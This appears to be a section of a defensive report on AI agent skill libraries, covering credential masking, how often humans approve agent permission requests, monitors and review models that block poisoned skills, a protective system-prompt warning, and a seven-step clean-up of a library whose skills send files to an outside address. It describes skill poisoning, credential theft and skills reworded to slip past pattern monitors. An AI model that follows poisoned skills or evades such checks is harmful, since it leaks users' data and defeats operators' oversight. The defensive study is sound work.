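OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use any credentials in its environment. It is safest to leave credentials out. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a set-up stage can use stored secrets to install software, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

That doesn't help if the agent needs to log in somewhere during the task. Claude Code has an optional feature called masking, which gives a sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder instead of the credential. A program outside the sandbox swaps in the real credential when the command contacts an approved site. The user has to list every credential to protect, because Anthropic doesn't supply a list.

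Masking keeps a harmful skill from stealing the credential but not from using it. If a masked login can delete a company's files, the skill can delete them too. Each login should therefore have as few rights as possible. For instance, the accounts agent could have a bank login that shows payments but can't make them.

### Human approval

A person can stop an action that the permission rules allow, but only if they read the request. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

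Anthropic also arranged an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through, the experiment replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A second model, trained to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers rejected only six that the model allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

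The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for automatic review. It has since made this review the default for new interactive sessions, while warning that it "does not guarantee safety". In a separate test, the reviewing model still missed 7 percent of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, even after improvements.

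One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Metere proposes separating actions by whether the program can undo them by itself. The program can restore a local file from a recent copy, but it cannot take back an email or a payment. If nobody has checked a skill, a person would have to approve every irreversible action it takes. Once a trusted reviewer had vouched for the skill, a person would be asked only about irreversible actions outside its permission list.

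The second rule would let the wrong bank details through, because the invoicing skill's list includes sending email. A person should have to approve every payment and every change to bank details, whatever the skill's status. Such requests would be rare enough for someone to read properly. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 percent of permission requests, which suggests that people pay attention to larger decisions. But they may have rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

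### Defences that interfere with each other

In a small study of the SkillJack attack, Ying and colleagues combined a model that reviewed skills before admission with a runtime monitor that blocked actions matching a fixed list of risky patterns. They tested these defences on 15 tasks designed to invite harmful behaviour, using skills that SkillX had made from poisoned records.

| Defence | Tasks with a trigger |
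|---|---|
| Review before admission | 1 of 15 |
| Runtime monitor | 0 of 15 |
| Both | 2 of 15 |

Adding the review made things worse because it changed which actions reached the monitor. The review removed some skills, so the agent selected others for the same tasks, and their actions didn't match the monitor's patterns. If the same actions had reached both filters, adding the review shouldn't have made things worse.

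The numbers are too small to establish this effect. If the two set-ups were equally good, two triggers would both fall in the combined run about one time in four. The result of 0 triggers in 15 tasks is also weak evidence. If the true rate of triggers is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{15}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is 0.18. The monitor could miss nearly one attack in five and still produce this result. Ying and colleagues also didn't measure how often the monitor blocked harmless actions.

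The review removed only 9.2 percent of the poisoned skills, and its result of 1 in 15 probably overstates how well it worked, because the model that did the review also helped decide what counted as a trigger. A harmful skill that the model failed to recognise could pass the review and then go uncounted.

With Anything2Skill, the monitor's original 16 patterns left triggers on 85 percent of 20 tasks, because the skills described similar actions in different words. Expanding the list to 54 patterns lowered the rate to 20 percent, and adding the review lowered it to 5 percent, so the two defences don't always interfere with each other. But the team fitted the longer list to failures it had already seen, so that list might do no better than the first on another system.

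Operators should test defences together as well as separately. Limits on what a skill can do are less fragile than lists of suspicious phrases. For example, a rule that blocks unknown web addresses works the same way however a skill describes an upload.

### A protective system prompt

Wu and colleagues wrote a warning for the agent's system prompt that takes effect earlier, when the agent reads a retrieved skill. It limited harmful new skills to at most 1.8 percent of tasks in the main EVOMAL tests. The highest rate in any test was 6.7 percent, or one task out of 15 on one model.

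The warning also worked when the researchers reworded the planted skills to get around it. In those tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added harmful skills on at most 1.3 percent of tasks. The researchers did not test an attacker who had the exact text of the warning and tuned an attack against it.

Most of the warning's benefit comes from telling the model to refuse a particular kind of copying. When Wu and colleagues replaced that instruction with general advice to be careful, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose to 30 to 31 percent, compared with 41.8 percent with no warning. The full warning also reduced this model's harmless copying from 13.7 to 2.0 percent of tasks.

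The warning works only if the model follows it. By contrast, according to Anthropic, the Claude Code program itself enforces the permission rules, and nothing written in a prompt can change what they allow. An operator who adds the warning still needs permissions and network limits in case the model doesn't follow it.

### Cleaning up a compromised library

Suppose that on 2 March a user of a pooled accounts system uploads a poisoned record in which the agent sends each finished file to an outside address. The evolver writes three skills from it. Agents then write five more by copying from those skills or from earlier copies.

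| Skill | Written from | Sends files out? |
|---|---|---|
| export-invoices | The poisoned record and two clean logs | Yes |
| monthly-report | The poisoned record | Yes |
| rename-attachments | The poisoned record | No, it learned only a naming rule |
| credit-notes | export-invoices | Yes |
| refund-list | export-invoices | Yes |
| supplier-statement | credit-notes | Yes |
| quarterly-report | monthly-report | Yes |
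| audit-pack | quarterly-report | Yes |

Deleting the record leaves all eight skills in the library, and seven of them still send files out. If the operator also deletes the three skills written directly from the record, the five copies remain. A full clean-up takes seven steps:

1. **Freeze writing and retrieval.** The operator stops the evolver, turns off skill searches and disconnects affected machines from the network. They also close every open session, because an agent may already have a skill in its context. Claude Code, for example, doesn't reread a loaded skill's file on later turns, so deleting the file would leave the instructions in the conversation. The operator keeps a copy of the library and logs for the investigation.
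2. **Find the source.** If someone caught audit-pack sending files, its lineage leads back through quarterly-report and monthly-report to the record. The operator then checks what else the same account uploaded. Activity logs help here, but Codex, for one, exports them only if the operator turned the feature on beforehand.
3. **Trace the descendants.** From the record, the operator follows the lineage forward to all eight skills. They also set aside the logs of every session that used one of the seven harmful skills, since the evolver could learn the same behaviour again from those logs.
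4. **Remove or rebuild them.** The seven harmful skills go. The evolver can write a new export-invoices from the two clean logs, as long as the old version isn't in its context. A reviewer can keep rename-attachments after reading it.
5. **Replace exposed credentials.** This covers every credential the harmful skills could have read, even if nobody saw it leave. The new ones should arrive after the harmful skills have gone, or the skills could steal those too. A login that can move money is an exception, and the operator should suspend it as soon as the affected machines are offline.
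6. **Restore from a known-good version.** The skills may have changed project files, settings or the library's own software. The operator restores these from copies made before 2 March. An agent's undo command may not be enough. In Claude Code, /rewind does not reverse edits made by skills that run in the background.
7. **Test before reopening.** The operator runs typical tasks in a sandbox with fake passwords and watches for attempts to send files out. The tests should carry the library over from one session to the next, in case a remaining skill rewrites another. A few users can then try the library before everyone gets it back.

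### When nobody kept the lineage

Without lineage, the operator can't reliably trace a path from the record to audit-pack. Searching the library for the outside address may reveal some of the harmful skills, and file dates and version history may reveal others. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove a skill is safe, because a model may have reworded the harmful part or moved the address into another file.

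The safer course is to restore the whole library from a copy made before the poisoned record could have arrived. Every skill written since that copy goes into quarantine, and a reviewer readmits the useful ones individually. Reviewing 200 skills at 15 to 30 minutes each would take 50 to 100 hours. Starting with the 20 most used would take 5 to 10 hours and might restore most of the benefit.

If there is no earlier copy, or nobody knows when the problem began, the operator should start again with an empty library. Agents can usually do routine work without stored skills, as Voyager did when crafting simpler tools. They will do worse on harder jobs for a while, so the operator can have people write or review the skills for those jobs first, and record the lineage of every new skill from the start.
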